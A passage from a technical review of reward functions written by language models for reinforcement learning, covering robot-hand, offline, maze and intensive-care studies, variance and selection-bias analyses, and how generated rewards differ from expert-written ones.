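*Text2Touch* (Field, Yang and colleagues, 2025) makes a more controlled hardware comparison. It starts from AnyRotate, a system in which a four-fingered hand with touch sensors turns an object while holding it clear of the palm. It replaces AnyRotate's hand-written reward and keeps the later stages of training and deployment the same.

Those later stages use a teacher policy and a student policy. The teacher trains in simulation with information that a real hand lacks, such as the object's exact position and speed. The student learns to copy the teacher's actions using only touch and joint sensors, then controls the physical hand. Each candidate reward had a probe run of 150 million steps, less than 2% of the 8 billion steps in full training.

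In simulation, the best reward from each of five language models averaged 5.1 to 5.3 rotations per episode, compared with 4.7 for the hand-written reward. However, the episodes averaged only 22 to 24 seconds, compared with 27 for the hand-written reward, because the hand lost control of the object sooner. Field and colleagues report that on the physical hand, which handled ten household objects, the generated rewards improved both rotation speed and grasp stability. The simulation results therefore predicted poorly which reward would give the steadier grasp.

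These rewards took a lot of searching and prompt engineering, so some of the work saved on the reward went into the prompt instead. Each model wrote 100 candidates with the final prompt. With Eureka's original prompt, the object turned less than a fifth of a rotation under even the best reward from each model. Field and colleagues had to list more than 70 variables with their types in the prompt, and let the model scale the bonus for success and the penalty for failure.

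Other recent work adds little to the comparison with hand-written rewards. *ROOT* addresses a fault like the one in DrEureka's first gait, where a robot told to trot pulls itself along with its front legs and drags the hind ones. *ROOT* uses a model that can interpret video to describe such faults in each simulated policy, and the search uses these descriptions. The researchers ran a trotting policy on a physical Unitree Go2, but their baselines were other language-model methods. Text2Reward's trial on a real robot arm did not include an expert reward either.

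*From LLM-Generated Specifications to Learned Quadruped Locomotion* (2026) reports only simulated tests and says that transfer to a physical robot has not yet been established. *MimicAgent* (2026) calls generated rewards brittle in practice, particularly for unusual robots such as quadrupeds on wheels. Instead, it uses a language model to produce rough trajectories for the robot to imitate.

### Scoring a reward without running a policy

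CARD's check that recorded successes earn more reward than recorded failures is also useful where trying out policies is too risky. *Causal Reward World Models* (2026) applies a similar test to attempts by a remote-controlled physical robot at tasks such as picking up a cube and lifting a pot. The score is the share of success–failure pairs in which the successful attempt earns more reward per step, so guessing would give 50%. Reward functions that a language model wrote with the help of a causal model of the task averaged 96.5%, compared with 53.9% for those written without the causal model.

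A test on logged data shows whether a reward function assigns high reward to success in recorded behaviour. It can't rule out reward hacking, because a trained policy might earn more reward through behaviour that isn't in the recordings.

In offline reinforcement learning, the policy also has to learn from logged data. Suppose the doctors in a hospital's records always gave a certain kind of patient a low dose. If a new policy chooses a high dose, the records don't show what would have happened. The usual search loop can't be used here because it has to run each new policy. Researchers can instead score the reward on the recorded runs, or estimate the policy's performance from runs in which people acted as it would.

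### Ranking rewards against one expert run

Sun, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *PROF*, score a reward by how clearly it favours one expert run. They make 10,000 worse copies of that run by adding small random errors to its observations and actions. The dominance score is then

$$S = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\text{share of logged runs earning at most } \lambda \;+\; \text{share of noisy copies earning less than } \lambda\right)$$

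where $\lambda$ is set 1% above the expert's return. GPT-4o writes five rewards, compares the highest- and lowest-scoring ones, and writes five new versions. The program uses the best reward to label every step in the log, and an offline algorithm called IQL trains a policy on the result.

A useless reward can get a high score. For example, if all the runs are equally long, a constant reward of 1 per step gets a perfect score, because every return is then below $\lambda$.

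Sun and colleagues removed the rewards from D4RL, a standard collection of logged data from simulated robots and mazes, and then tested PROF on the remaining data.

| Reward used to train IQL | Nine locomotion datasets | Six maze datasets |
|---|---|---|
| The benchmark's own | 692.4 | 378.0 |
| SEABO | 713.3 | 400.8 |
| PROF | 724.8 | 409.4 |

SEABO, which uses no language model and rewards similarity to the expert run, achieved about two-thirds to three-quarters of PROF's gain over the benchmark's rewards. Scores varied less across five seeds with PROF's rewards than with the benchmark's on 12 of the 15 datasets, but SEABO also reduced the variation on 13. The greater stability therefore doesn't seem to depend on a language model.

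Policy performance peaked after one round of reward refinement on the locomotion tasks and two on the mazes, then declined. The dominance score could not have fallen, because PROF always keeps the reward with the highest score. Sun and colleagues suggest that later rounds risk reward hacking. They found the best number of rounds by testing finished policies in the simulator, which someone with only logged data could not do. They also used the benchmark's hidden rewards to identify the expert run.

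### Subgoals as shaping rewards

Gu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *STO-RL*, give the language model a smaller job. ChatGPT 5.0 divides a maze into an ordered list of subgoals and assigns every cell to one of them. A fixed formula then computes a potential,

$$\Phi(s_t, t) = -\frac{t}{T} \cdot \frac{1}{k_t}$$

where $t$ is the current step, $T$ is the time limit and $k_t$ is the number of the current subgoal. The program adds $\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}, t+1) - \Phi(s_t, t)$ to a reward of 1 for reaching the exit. With a limit of 100 steps and $\gamma = 0.991$, an agent at step 10 in the first subgoal loses 0.009 by staying there and gains 0.045 by moving to the second.

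The potential is nonzero at the end of a run, so the guarantee that shaping leaves the best policy unchanged doesn't strictly apply. But the leftover term penalises late arrival and failure, which the designers want.

Gu and colleagues recorded 1,000 runs for each of four mazes by mixing expert actions with random ones. In the two simplest mazes, every method learned to reach the exit by the shortest path each time, but STO-RL did so in fewer training iterations. Its learning curves also rose faster in the two harder mazes, where the agent pushes a ball with continuous forces. Speed here is measured in updates on a fixed log, since the agent never interacts with the maze during training. The published curves support a faster start, but they don't include a count of the iterations needed to reach a set success rate.

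Success rates in the harder mazes, each from 100 trials in the simulator, were less one-sided.

| Method | U-shaped maze | Larger maze |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded runs | 49% | 51% |
| IQL with the sparse reward | 24% | 17% |
| HIQL, a hierarchical version of IQL | 47% | 38% |
| Imitation with the same subgoals | 21% | 58% |
| STO-RL | 68% | 55% |

STO-RL did far better than IQL with the sparse reward, but in the larger maze it did no better than imitation. None of the baselines used a dense reward written by a person, such as one based on distance to the exit, so the results show only that a language model's subgoals can improve on a sparse reward.

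To test the effect of imperfect subgoals, Gu and colleagues had four language models divide the larger maze. Two of them, ChatGPT 5.0 and DeepSeek-R1, included a dead end as a step on the way to the exit. An appendix to *STO-RL* shows one list that puts the dead end second, before the central corridor that the agent must cross to reach it. Gu and colleagues report that success rates remained competitive under all four lists.

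The shaping formula helps explain this, because an agent that enters the dead end gains reward but loses it on the way out. However, the test covers only the mistakes four models made in one maze. It does not gradually increase the noise to find where the method fails, and STO-RL has no way to correct a bad list.

### Intensive care records

Medicine is the hardest case, because the finished policy can't be checked in a simulator. In *MEDR*, Xu, Habib and colleagues (2026) used records from three intensive-care databases to train their system, medR, to choose fluids and blood-pressure drugs for sepsis (7,501 patients), ventilator settings (2,168) and dialysis doses (857).

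The language model selects the most relevant measurements, which clinicians check, and writes a potential $\Phi$ that is higher when they are closer to healthy values. Older measurements count for less. The reward is

$$\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}, t+1) - \Phi(s_t, t) - \lambda\, C(a_t)$$

where $C$ is the cost of the treatment and $\lambda$ is its weight. There is no separate reward for survival, so, as with Eureka, there is no original best policy to preserve.

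Xu and colleagues also make the potential shrink over time to encourage early recovery, but the formula as written doesn't do this when the length of stay is fixed. The changes in potential telescope, so the agent gradually loses what it gained by stabilising the patient early, and only the final state and the treatment penalties affect the return. Early recovery increases the return only if it also ends the stay sooner.

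To choose between candidate rewards, the program measures how total reward correlates, across the recorded patients, with survival and stable organ function, with fresher data, and with more improvement for less treatment. It then picks the candidate with the best balance of the three correlations. The prompt had asked for rewards based on the same three ideas, so high scores partly show that the model followed its instructions.

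For the finished policies, Xu and colleagues used weighted importance sampling, which gives more weight to patients whose doctors acted as the policy would:

$$\hat V = \frac{\sum_i w_i G_i}{\sum_i w_i}, \qquad w_i = \prod_t \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{b(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

Here $G_i$ is patient $i$'s return, $\pi$ is the policy's probability of choosing the recorded treatment, and $b$ is the clinicians' probability. The weights can become extreme because the sepsis records cover up to 72 hourly steps. If the policy is 10% more likely than the clinicians to choose the recorded treatment at each of 72 steps, the patient's weight is about 955. If it is 10% less likely, the weight is about 0.0005. A few patients can therefore determine most of the estimate.

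The estimates below include 95% confidence intervals, and higher is better. The second row takes the best of the hand-written rewards for each task.

| Policy | Sepsis | Ventilation | Dialysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | −54.5 (−55.5 to −53.5) | −56.9 (−57.3 to −56.6) | −87.6 (−92.5 to −82.8) |
| Best hand-written reward | −13.1 (−14.0 to −12.2) | −24.3 (−25.6 to −23.2) | −35.0 (−51.3 to −17.4) |
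| GPT-5's reward, one attempt | −28.7 (−31.1 to −25.8) | −22.0 (−24.7 to −19.3) | −39.9 (−53.4 to −26.4) |
| medR with GPT-4 | −12.4 (−13.1 to −11.6) | −19.0 (−20.8 to −17.1) | −34.7 (−52.7 to −16.5) |

Xu and colleagues report that medR scored 60% to 77% higher than the clinicians. These percentages are weak evidence about patients' health, because the returns were calculated with another generated reward, written by DeepSeek-R1. The clinicians were not trying to maximise that reward, and policies trained on hand-written rewards also beat them by wide margins. medR has a clear advantage over the best hand-written reward only for ventilation. The two are nearly tied for dialysis, and their intervals overlap for sepsis. GPT-5's single attempt did much worse than the best hand-written reward for sepsis, so medR's structure and selection process seem to matter.

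Among sepsis patients who survived, medR's policy chose the same combination of treatments as the doctors only about 28% of the time. The records therefore contain little direct evidence about what would happen if doctors followed the policy. Xu and colleagues say the method needs rigorous testing on future patients, with human oversight, before it is used clinically. No patient has received treatment chosen by the policy, and a better score under DeepSeek-R1's reward can't show that more patients would survive.

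## Controlled tests of reliability, variance and total training cost

A generated reward may beat a hand-crafted one because the reward itself is better, or because of a better prompt, extra training or luck. Wang and colleagues ran controls to separate these explanations. They trained PPO agents on 13 simulated tasks, mostly with ten seeds per condition, and Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote most of the rewards.

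### Results on grid worlds and simulated robots

Nine of the tasks are grid worlds in which the agent sees only nearby cells and earns the environment's own reward only for finishing. DoorKey is the key-and-door task described earlier. In KeyCorridor, the agent searches the rooms along a corridor for the key, and in LavaGap, it has to get past lava. The other four tasks use simulated robots. Two are arms that reach for a target, and the other two, HalfCheetah and Hopper, move forward.

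The table gives the mean and standard deviation, over ten seeds, of the percentage success rate in the last 100 training episodes. For "one draft", the language model wrote the reward once. For "refined", it could revise the reward up to three times after probe runs. A person wrote the hand-crafted rewards and tuned the size of their bonuses.

| Task | No shaping | One draft | Refined | Hand-crafted |
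|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey-5×5 | 99.8 ± 0.4 | 85.3 ± 31.4 | 99.7 ± 0.5 | 99.9 ± 0.3 |
| DoorKey-8×8 | 2.3 ± 1.1 | 58.3 ± 47.3 | 97.6 ± 3.0 | 100.0 ± 0.0 |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7 ± 5.3 | 31.2 ± 37.1 | 86.7 ± 28.5 | 29.2 ± 17.8 |
| UnlockPickup | 0.1 ± 0.3 | 15.8 ± 7.8 | 24.3 ± 10.3 | 18.9 ± 5.2 |
| LavaGap | 64.4 ± 23.7 | 38.2 ± 19.3 | 54.4 ± 13.7 | 63.1 ± 15.6 |
| FourRooms | 27.2 ± 4.2 | 19.9 ± 6.5 | 23.3 ± 7.2 | 17.7 ± 2.9 |

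Refinement helped most on DoorKey-8×8 and KeyCorridor, and on KeyCorridor the refined rewards did far better than the hand-crafted one. On LavaGap and FourRooms, agents did best with no shaping, perhaps because neither task has a key or a door that a reward could use as a milestone. On the three remaining grid worlds, no method succeeded more than 8% of the time.

A single draft was unreliable. The ten runs each used a different draft, and their success rates on DoorKey-8×8 averaged 58% with a standard deviation of 47 points. The largest possible standard deviation for ten rates with that average is about 50 points, so most drafts must have worked almost perfectly or hardly at all.

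The study also shows that an untuned baseline can mislead. One comparison method gave agents a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states. At the weight used in the main experiment, the bonus reduced success on DoorKey-5×5 to 13%, but at a tenth of that weight agents solved the task every time. None of the weights Wang and colleagues tried worked on DoorKey-8×8.

### How the drafts failed

Wang and colleagues read through the generated code and found two common faults and a rarer one. They don't report how often each occurred.

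One common fault was reward flooding, in which step bonuses outweigh the reward for finishing, as in the earlier robot calculation. One draft reward function for DoorKey-8×8 gave 0.02 for each step forward, so the agent learned to walk in circles and completed the task only about 5% of the time.

The other common fault was misreading the interface. In the grid worlds, action 0 turns left and action 2 moves forward, but some drafts used the wrong numbers. Others looked up variables that did not exist. These errors depended heavily on the prompt. When Wang and colleagues listed every action and variable in it, none of the functions they evaluated contained an invalid action or variable.

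The less common fault was reward shaping that was too weak to guide the agent. It is hard to diagnose because results are also flat when the learning algorithm performs poorly for other reasons.

### False alarms about reward hacking

After each probe run, a program checks for these faults and adds warnings to the next prompt. If the average reward per episode is above 0.5 but the success rate is below 20%, it warns of reward hacking. If the average reward is below 0.1 and the success rate is below 10%, it warns that the shaping may be too weak. It can also report stalled progress, but only after more than 1,000 episodes, so this warning can't appear after the standard 500-episode probe.

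The reward-hacking rule failed on HalfCheetah and Hopper. These tasks have no finish line, so the program recorded a success rate of zero however well the agent moved. Zero success combined with average rewards of about 2,000 triggered a reward-hacking warning in every round, and the language model responded by removing reward terms that had been helping.

Wang and colleagues replaced the rule with a comparison between the two halves of each probe run. The false alarms stopped, but refinement still brought no clear benefit. On HalfCheetah, the average return was 2,215 with refined rewards and 2,190 with a single draft. On Hopper, the averages were 472 and 485, respectively. These differences are much smaller than the standard deviations, which were all above 100.

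The hacking warning may also mislead the model in grid worlds, but the evidence is weak. In a test with three seeds, removing it raised success on KeyCorridor from 71% to 100%. Removing the warning about stalled progress lowered success on the same task from 71% to 18%, even though that warning could never have appeared in these runs. That 53-point drop therefore reflects variation between runs, and the 29-point rise may too.

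### Repeat runs on KeyCorridor

Several of these side experiments repeated the standard refinement procedure with newly generated rewards, so they also provide a check on the main results. On DoorKey-8×8, five such repeats, each with three to five seeds, averaged between 93% and 100%, in line with the original 97.6%.

On KeyCorridor, the five repeats averaged 71%, 55%, 53%, 40% and 35%, all well below the original 86.7%, which probably came from a lucky set of runs. Pooled with the original ten runs, they average roughly 60%, still about twice the success rate of the hand-crafted reward.

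### What the feedback contributed

Refinement gives the language model another attempt, the numbers from the probe run, general advice about common faults and specific warnings. Wang and colleagues removed some of these to find out which mattered.

| Feedback given to the model | DoorKey-8×8 | KeyCorridor |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers, general advice and specific warnings | 97.6% | 86.7% |
| Numbers and general advice | 87.6% | 70.7% |
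| Numbers only | 68.6% | 11.5% |

Refinement with only the numbers and a request for a better reward was little better than a single draft on DoorKey-8×8 and worse on KeyCorridor, so another attempt was not enough by itself. The general advice recovered much of the loss. The specific warnings may have helped further, but the 95% confidence intervals for their effect include zero on both tasks. On DoorKey-8×8, much of the difference came from one seed, on which the agent succeeded 1% of the time without the warnings and 100% with them.

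General advice needs no probe run, so it can go into the first prompt. Wang and colleagues tested this with three language models, comparing a single draft with a refined version. The prompts for both contained the same complete interface description and advice. Each refinement started from the draft it was compared with, and both used the same training seed.

| Model and task | One draft | Refined | Difference (95% interval) |
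|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5, DoorKey-8×8 | 79.2% | 94.6% | +15.4 (−5.5 to 43.8) |
| Haiku 4.5, KeyCorridor | 52.1% | 46.5% | −5.6 (−40.3 to 30.5) |
| Opus 5, DoorKey-8×8 | 91.1% | 99.9% | +8.8 (−0.3 to 26.7) |
| Opus 5, KeyCorridor | 84.2% | 99.9% | +15.7 (3.7 to 29.4) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, DoorKey-8×8 | 99.5% | 99.6% | +0.1 (−0.8 to 1.3) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, KeyCorridor | 62.7% | 77.9% | +15.2 (−25.1 to 51.9) |

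If refinement had no effect and the six comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one false positive at the usual 5% threshold would be about 26%. Wang and colleagues therefore used the Holm correction, which multiplies the smallest p-value by six, the next smallest by five, and so on. None of the differences was significant after this correction.

None of the six tests would have been significant even without the correction. The strongest evidence came from Opus 5 on KeyCorridor, where refinement improved four of the ten runs and made no difference to the other six. If refinement had no effect, all four changes would go in the same direction one time in eight, so the p-value is 0.125 before correction and 0.75 after it. With results this variable, ten seeds are too few to rule out a gain of 15 points from refinement. The experiment does show that a good first prompt and a stronger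 model can make refinement unnecessary on some tasks. For example, agents trained with DeepSeek's first-draft rewards solved DoorKey-8×8 more often than agents trained with Haiku's refined rewards.

Trying several rewards and keeping the best can also replace diagnosis. Wang and colleagues had Haiku write three independent drafts, gave each a probe run and fully trained the best one. This procedure used as many episodes as refinement and reached 92.3% on DoorKey-8×8 and 60.1% on KeyCorridor. In another test, Haiku wrote two drafts and two revisions from a prompt without specific warnings. The best of the four averaged 98.4% and 61.7% on the two tasks, compared with 94.6% and 46.5% for diagnostic refinement with the same prompt. Neither difference was statistically significant.

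### Separating luck in the reward from luck in training

If someone asks a language model for a reward and trains a policy on it, the result depends on which reward the model happens to write and on how training happens to go. With $f$ as the reward function and $J$ as the policy's final score, the total variance splits into two parts:

$$\operatorname{Var}(J) = \operatorname{Var}_f\big(\mathbb{E}[J \mid f]\big) + \mathbb{E}_f\big[\operatorname{Var}(J \mid f)\big]$$

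The first part measures how much the average score differs from one reward function to another. The second measures how much scores vary when the reward function stays the same.

For example, suppose the model is equally likely to write reward A, which averages 90% success, or reward B, which averages 10%, and results for each have a standard deviation of 10 points. Each average is 40 points from the overall mean of 50%, so the variance between rewards is $40^2 = 1{,}600$, and the variance within each reward is $10^2 = 100$. The choice of reward therefore accounts for 1,600 of the total 1,700, or 94% of the variance.

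Wang and colleagues first estimated the variance from seeds and from reward functions separately. On DoorKey-8×8, training with one generated reward on ten seeds gave a standard deviation of 0.3 points, compared with 47.5 points for ten different rewards on one seed. But a single reward function or seed may not be typical, and on some tasks the shares calculated this way came to several times the total variance.

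A better design crosses the two. On four tasks, Wang and colleagues took five generated rewards and five seeds and trained all 25 combinations. In a table with one row per reward, the row averages show how much the rewards differ. Some of that difference is luck, because each row contains only five runs, so the estimate subtracts it:

$$\hat\sigma^2_{\text{reward}} = \frac{MS_{\text{reward}} - MS_{\text{residual}}}{5}$$

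$MS_{\text{reward}}$ is five times the variance of the row averages. $MS_{\text{residual}}$ is the variation left after removing the row and column averages. The same calculation for columns gives the share due to seeds. The brackets contain 95% intervals.

| Task | Choice of reward | Seed | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey-8×8 | 96% (66–100) | 0% (0–13) | 4% (0–26) |
| KeyCorridor | 50% (0–90) | 0% (0–51) | 50% (6–94) |
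| Reacher (arm) | 19% (0–70) | 23% (0–100) | 57% (0–86) |
| Hopper | 7% (0–63) | 30% (0–81) | 63% (13–93) |

The seed column measures only the effect that a seed has on all reward functions equally. If a seed works better with one reward function than another, that difference is counted in the residual, so the residual probably contains much of the randomness of training. The intervals are very wide, and the main source of variation is clear only for DoorKey-8×8.

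### What the variance means for stability claims

Researchers usually test stability between seeds by training several times with one generated reward, which measures variation between training runs but not between rewards. On DoorKey-8×8, such a test could give a standard deviation of 0.3 points, while someone who asked the same model for a new reward would face a standard deviation of 47 points. Researchers who claim that generated rewards are stable therefore have to specify whether they used the same reward in every run. For example, Casas and colleagues' satellite results apply to two particular rewards, and a new search might produce a less stable one.

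Refinement made results more consistent on DoorKey-8×8, where the standard deviation fell from 47.3 to 3.0 points. But results varied less with hand-crafted rewards than with refined ones on seven of the nine grid worlds. This comparison somewhat favors hand-crafted rewards, because they stayed the same across seeds while each seed had its own generated reward. It is still the relevant comparison for an engineer deciding whether to use the method once or write a reward by hand.

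When the choice of reward explains little of the variance, as may be the case on Hopper, swapping one generated reward for another is unlikely to make training much more stable. More training or a better-tuned algorithm would be more promising.

### Counting the probe runs

On both DoorKey tasks, agents reached 80% success in fewer episodes with refined rewards than with hand-crafted ones. That comparison leaves out the probe runs used for refinement, which can add 1,500 episodes to a final run of 3,000. If a refined reward reached the target in 600 episodes and a hand-crafted one took 1,000, counting all the probe runs would raise the refined total to 2,100. The hand-crafted total would also leave out any training the designer used to tune the bonuses.

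To check whether refinement won simply by using more episodes, Wang and colleagues gave the other methods the same total.

| Task and total episodes | No shaping | One draft | Refined |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey-8×8, 4,500 | 4.7% | 57.9% | 97.6% |
| KeyCorridor, 4,500 | 12.9% | 54.8% | 86.7% |
| Hopper, 1,600 (return) | 882 | – | 525 |

Extra training clearly doesn't explain the gain from refinement on DoorKey-8×8. Refinement also stays ahead on KeyCorridor, but its advantage there is less certain than it appears in the table, because extra training raised the success rate for single drafts from 31.2% to 54.8%, close to what refinement achieved in the repeat runs.

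On Hopper, training with the environment's own reward performed best by a wide margin. Its return rose from 453 after 1,000 episodes to 882 after 1,600, so the agent mainly needed more training. The refined figure comes from the version with false alarms. The corrected version reached 472, also after 1,000 episodes of final training. The 600 episodes used for probe runs would have been better used for training with the environment's reward.

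Shorter probes would require less training but make the feedback less reliable. With 300 episodes per probe, one of three DoorKey-8×8 runs ended at 0% success, while all three worked with 500.

Reward searches take much longer for complex robots. *Beyond Scripted Search* (Li, Tan and Wang, 2026) tested a system in which a language-model agent can consult the complete record of earlier attempts before writing new rewards. Across ten two-handed tasks, training and evaluating one candidate took about an hour on average, with task averages ranging from 23 minutes to more than two hours. A search of 128 candidates would therefore take around 128 hours if the candidates were run one at a time.

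If the reward that wins such a search halves the length of each later training run, it takes 256 later runs to recover the computing time the search used. Faster convergence alone can't justify a search of that size for a policy trained only once. A better justification is that training might otherwise fail altogether. On these ten tasks, policies trained on the success signal alone succeeded 1.4% of the time, while those trained on the best rewards from Li, Tan and Wang's system averaged 91.8%.

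### Selection bias

The 91.8% comes from the highest scores the search found, with every candidate trained on the same seed. As with Eureka's batches, choosing the highest score favors lucky runs. If all candidates were equally good, luck alone would put the best of 16 about 1.8 standard deviations above the true average, and the best of 128 about 2.6.

If 16 rewards all lead to 60% success on average, and single runs vary with a standard deviation of 10 points, the best reward after one run each will score about 78%. Averaging three runs per reward lowers that to about 70%. Training again with the winning reward on new seeds would give about 60%. *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the same selection bias in the choice of algorithm settings, where it grows with the number of options and shrinks with the number of runs per option.

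In practice, some rewards really are better than others, so part of the winner's lead will last. If scores are roughly normal, the share of its lead over the average candidate that should remain after retraining is

$$\frac{\sigma_f^2}{\sigma_f^2 + \sigma_t^2 / m}$$

where $\sigma_f^2$ is the variance due to the choice of reward, $\sigma_t^2$ is all the other variance, and $m$ is the number of training runs per candidate. The 5×5 estimates allow a rough calculation for one run each. On DoorKey-8×8, the winner should keep about 96% of its lead, so picking the best draft works well. On Hopper it should keep only about 7%, and most apparent winners would be lucky runs. Ten runs per candidate would raise the Hopper figure to about 44%, at ten times the cost.

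*Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (Metoyer, 2026) gives an example from a search that used no language model. Each candidate was a set of 12 numbers that controlled bonuses for events such as picking up an object. Metoyer compared random search with CMA-ES, an algorithm that gradually concentrates on promising settings. Each method tried 120 candidates on two grid worlds, with three seeds per task. Metoyer then trained agents with the best three candidates from each method, using ten new seeds per task. The scores are average success over all of training, from 0 to 1.

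| Finalists | Scores in the search | Scores on new seeds |
|---|---|---|
| CMA-ES | 0.71, 0.69, 0.68 | 0.59, 0.60, 0.50 |
| Random search | 0.61, 0.58, 0.51 | 0.63, 0.63, 0.62 |

Every CMA-ES finalist outscored every random-search finalist during the search, but the order reversed on new seeds. Selection bias can explain why the CMA-ES scores fell, but not why the random-search scores rose. Metoyer notes that the different sets of seeds might explain both changes, but tested neither explanation.

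The remedy is to retrain with the chosen reward on seeds not used in the search, and to report only those results. *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them* (Eimer, Lindauer and Raileanu, 2023) recommends the same separation for algorithm settings. If the new runs are also used to choose among the finalists, as Metoyer's were, their scores contain some selection bias too, and the final test needs a third set of seeds. Metoyer used 20 more seeds per task for this test and found no significant advantage for the CMA-ES winner over the random-search winner on the two tasks from the search.

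Eureka's final evaluation already follows this practice for training seeds. Li, Tan and Wang retrained on five new seeds only for some additional plots, so their main success rates are probably too high for every method they compared. New seeds can't correct a flawed task metric, since a reward that exploits the metric will do so on any seed.

An engineer who needs only one working policy can keep a lucky one from the search if it still performs well in new test episodes. This holds even when training again with the same reward would usually produce a worse policy.

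### Ten complete searches per task

Retraining with a winning reward shows how reliable that reward is, but not how reliable the search is. Cardenoso and Caarls (2025), in *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*, tested the search's reliability by repeating the entire search ten times for each of five simulated tasks. They compared Eureka with their own system, LEARN-Opt, which doesn't need a person to supply a task metric. Its language model reads a task description and writes three programs that judge the trained policies and vote on the best candidate.

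Each search ran for five rounds with eight candidates per round, using the small model GPT-4.1 nano. Cardenoso and Caarls then trained with the winning reward from each search, once on the search's seed and once on each of four new seeds. They scored the results with their own metrics. The table shows performance on the new seeds alongside results for the simulator's default reward.

| Task and measure | Default | Eureka, average of 10 | Eureka, best of 10 | LEARN-Opt, average of 10 | LEARN-Opt, best of 10 |
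|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole: angle error (×10⁻³, lower is better) | 4.80 | 5.02 | 4.52 | 5.59 | 3.40 |
| Quadcopter: distance from target (lower is better) | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.34 | 0.75 | 0.39 |
| Ant: speed (higher is better) | 7.04 | 5.55 | 7.82 | 5.30 | 8.07 |
| Humanoid: speed (higher is better) | 5.79 | 3.99 | 5.90 | 4.46 | 5.42 |
| Robot arm: share of time with drawer open (higher is better) | 0.36 | 0.07 | 0.26 | 0.15 | 0.52 |

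For both systems, the best reward from a single complete search performed worse on average than the default reward on all five tasks. The best reward from ten searches beat the default on four tasks for each system. Ten Eureka searches required up to 400 candidate training runs per task, as many as in its original experiments.

The best-of-ten results also contain some selection bias, because Cardenoso and Caarls used the same four new seeds to choose the best reward and to score it. The bias is probably small for the Ant task, where results varied much more across LEARN-Opt's ten searches than across repeated runs with the default reward. A bigger problem is that they used their own metrics to identify the best search. They designed LEARN-Opt for people without a task metric, who would need another way to choose.

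LEARN-Opt's rewards also seemed to overfit the seed used in the search. On the drawer task, the ten winning rewards kept the drawer open 36% of the time on that seed and 15% on new seeds. Eureka's averages did not drop this way on most tasks, though Eureka did badly on the drawer task with any seed. Cardenoso and Caarls attribute that failure to a mismatch between the task and the source code in Eureka's prompt.

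Cardenoso and Caarls then gave LEARN-Opt the predefined metrics during the search. On the Ant task, average speed on new seeds rose from 5.30 to 7.01, and the standard deviation between searches fell from 2.50 to 0.41. A good task metric made the search far more consistent, but the winning rewards still only matched the default reward's 7.04 on average. Most of the other language models they tried, including small versions of Gemini and Qwen, also averaged below the default. They did not test the largest models of the time, and Wang and colleagues' results with Opus 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro suggest that stronger models may write reliable rewards more often.

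## Hidden objectives: what the generated reward code contains

Li and colleagues say their language model could uncover objectives that a person would overlook. A reward can reliably train good policies without containing any such objectives. The claim should be testable because anyone can read the generated code, but "hidden objective" can mean three different things.

### Three meanings of "hidden objective"

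An intermediate goal helps the agent reach an aim the designer has stated. The backlog and position terms in the drone studies are intermediate goals because they serve the delay and energy targets the researchers had chosen. An unstated preference is something the designer wanted but left out, such as smooth flight when the task metric covers only delay. An unwanted aim is one the reward creates by mistake. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a drone that hovers near users to collect a coverage reward while dangerously draining its battery.

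Different evidence would establish each one.

| Kind of objective | Result of removing the term and retraining | What the designers think of it |
|---|---|---|
| Intermediate goal | The task metric gets worse, or learning slows down | They want it only because it helps |
| Unstated preference | A separate measure of the preference gets worse | They endorse it, though their own reward left it out |
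| Unwanted aim | The task metric, or something else they care about, improves | They reject it |

One term can fit two rows. A penalty for jerky movement might speed up learning and also be something the designer wants.

### How Eureka's rewards differ from the experts'

Ma and colleagues tested whether Eureka's rewards were new or just the experts' rewards in different code. For each training run on the nine Isaac tasks, they collected every transition (a step from one state to the next) and calculated both Eureka's reward and the expert's reward for it. They then computed the Pearson correlation between the two sets of values. A correlation of 1 means the two rewards rise and fall together in a straight line, and −1 means one falls in a straight line as the other rises.

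Most of Eureka's rewards correlated only weakly with the expert-written rewards but trained better policies. A few correlated negatively and trained much better ones. Average correlations were lower on harder tasks. Ma and colleagues suggest this is because experts' rewards are further from optimal on those tasks. But harder tasks have more variables, and so more ways to write the same goal, which could also lower the correlations.

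Low correlation between two rewards can't show that they have different objectives. Suppose a robot arm starts 16 centimetres from its target and halves the distance at every step. If the reward is minus the remaining distance, the arm receives −8, −4, −2 and −1. If a second designer adds 2 points to that reward for every centimetre of progress, the arm receives 8, 4, 2 and 1. The correlation between the two rewards is −1, but they have the same best policy because the addition is potential-based shaping, given a discount factor of 1 and an episode that ends at the target.

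*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) introduced a comparison called EPIC that removes this effect. Before computing the correlation, it converts each reward to a standard form:

$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big]$$

Capital letters stand for randomly drawn states and actions. If a designer adds shaping to $R$, the potentials in the four terms cancel and $C(R)$ stays the same. *STARC* (2023) notes that two rewards that differ only by shaping and a positive scale factor have an EPIC distance of zero.

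EPIC draws $S$ and $S'$ independently, so it can include jumps that no robot could make. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) warns that learned rewards give inaccurate values on such unfamiliar data. Reward code is less exposed to this problem, but impossible jumps would still count towards the result. Eureka's analysis used real transitions, but only from states that a policy trained on Eureka's reward had visited, and it did not convert the rewards to a standard form.

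Ma and colleagues argue that the negatively correlated rewards show Eureka discovering design principles that may run counter to human intuition. Neither of the two examples they print seems to contain a new objective.

Eureka's cabinet reward has a correlation of −0.30. Its three terms reward the robot for bringing its gripper close to the handle, bringing its fingers close to the handle, and opening the drawer. These are obvious choices, and L2R's functions for the same task, most of them based on the expert's terms, also cover the hand's distance and the drawer's position. Eureka's drawer term is unusually steep. It is $e^{20x}$, where $x$ is how far the drawer is open, so it equals about 55 at $x = 0.2$ and about 2,440 at 0.39, the point that counts as success. The other two terms never exceed 1 each. A linear correlation is a poor measure for such a steep curve.

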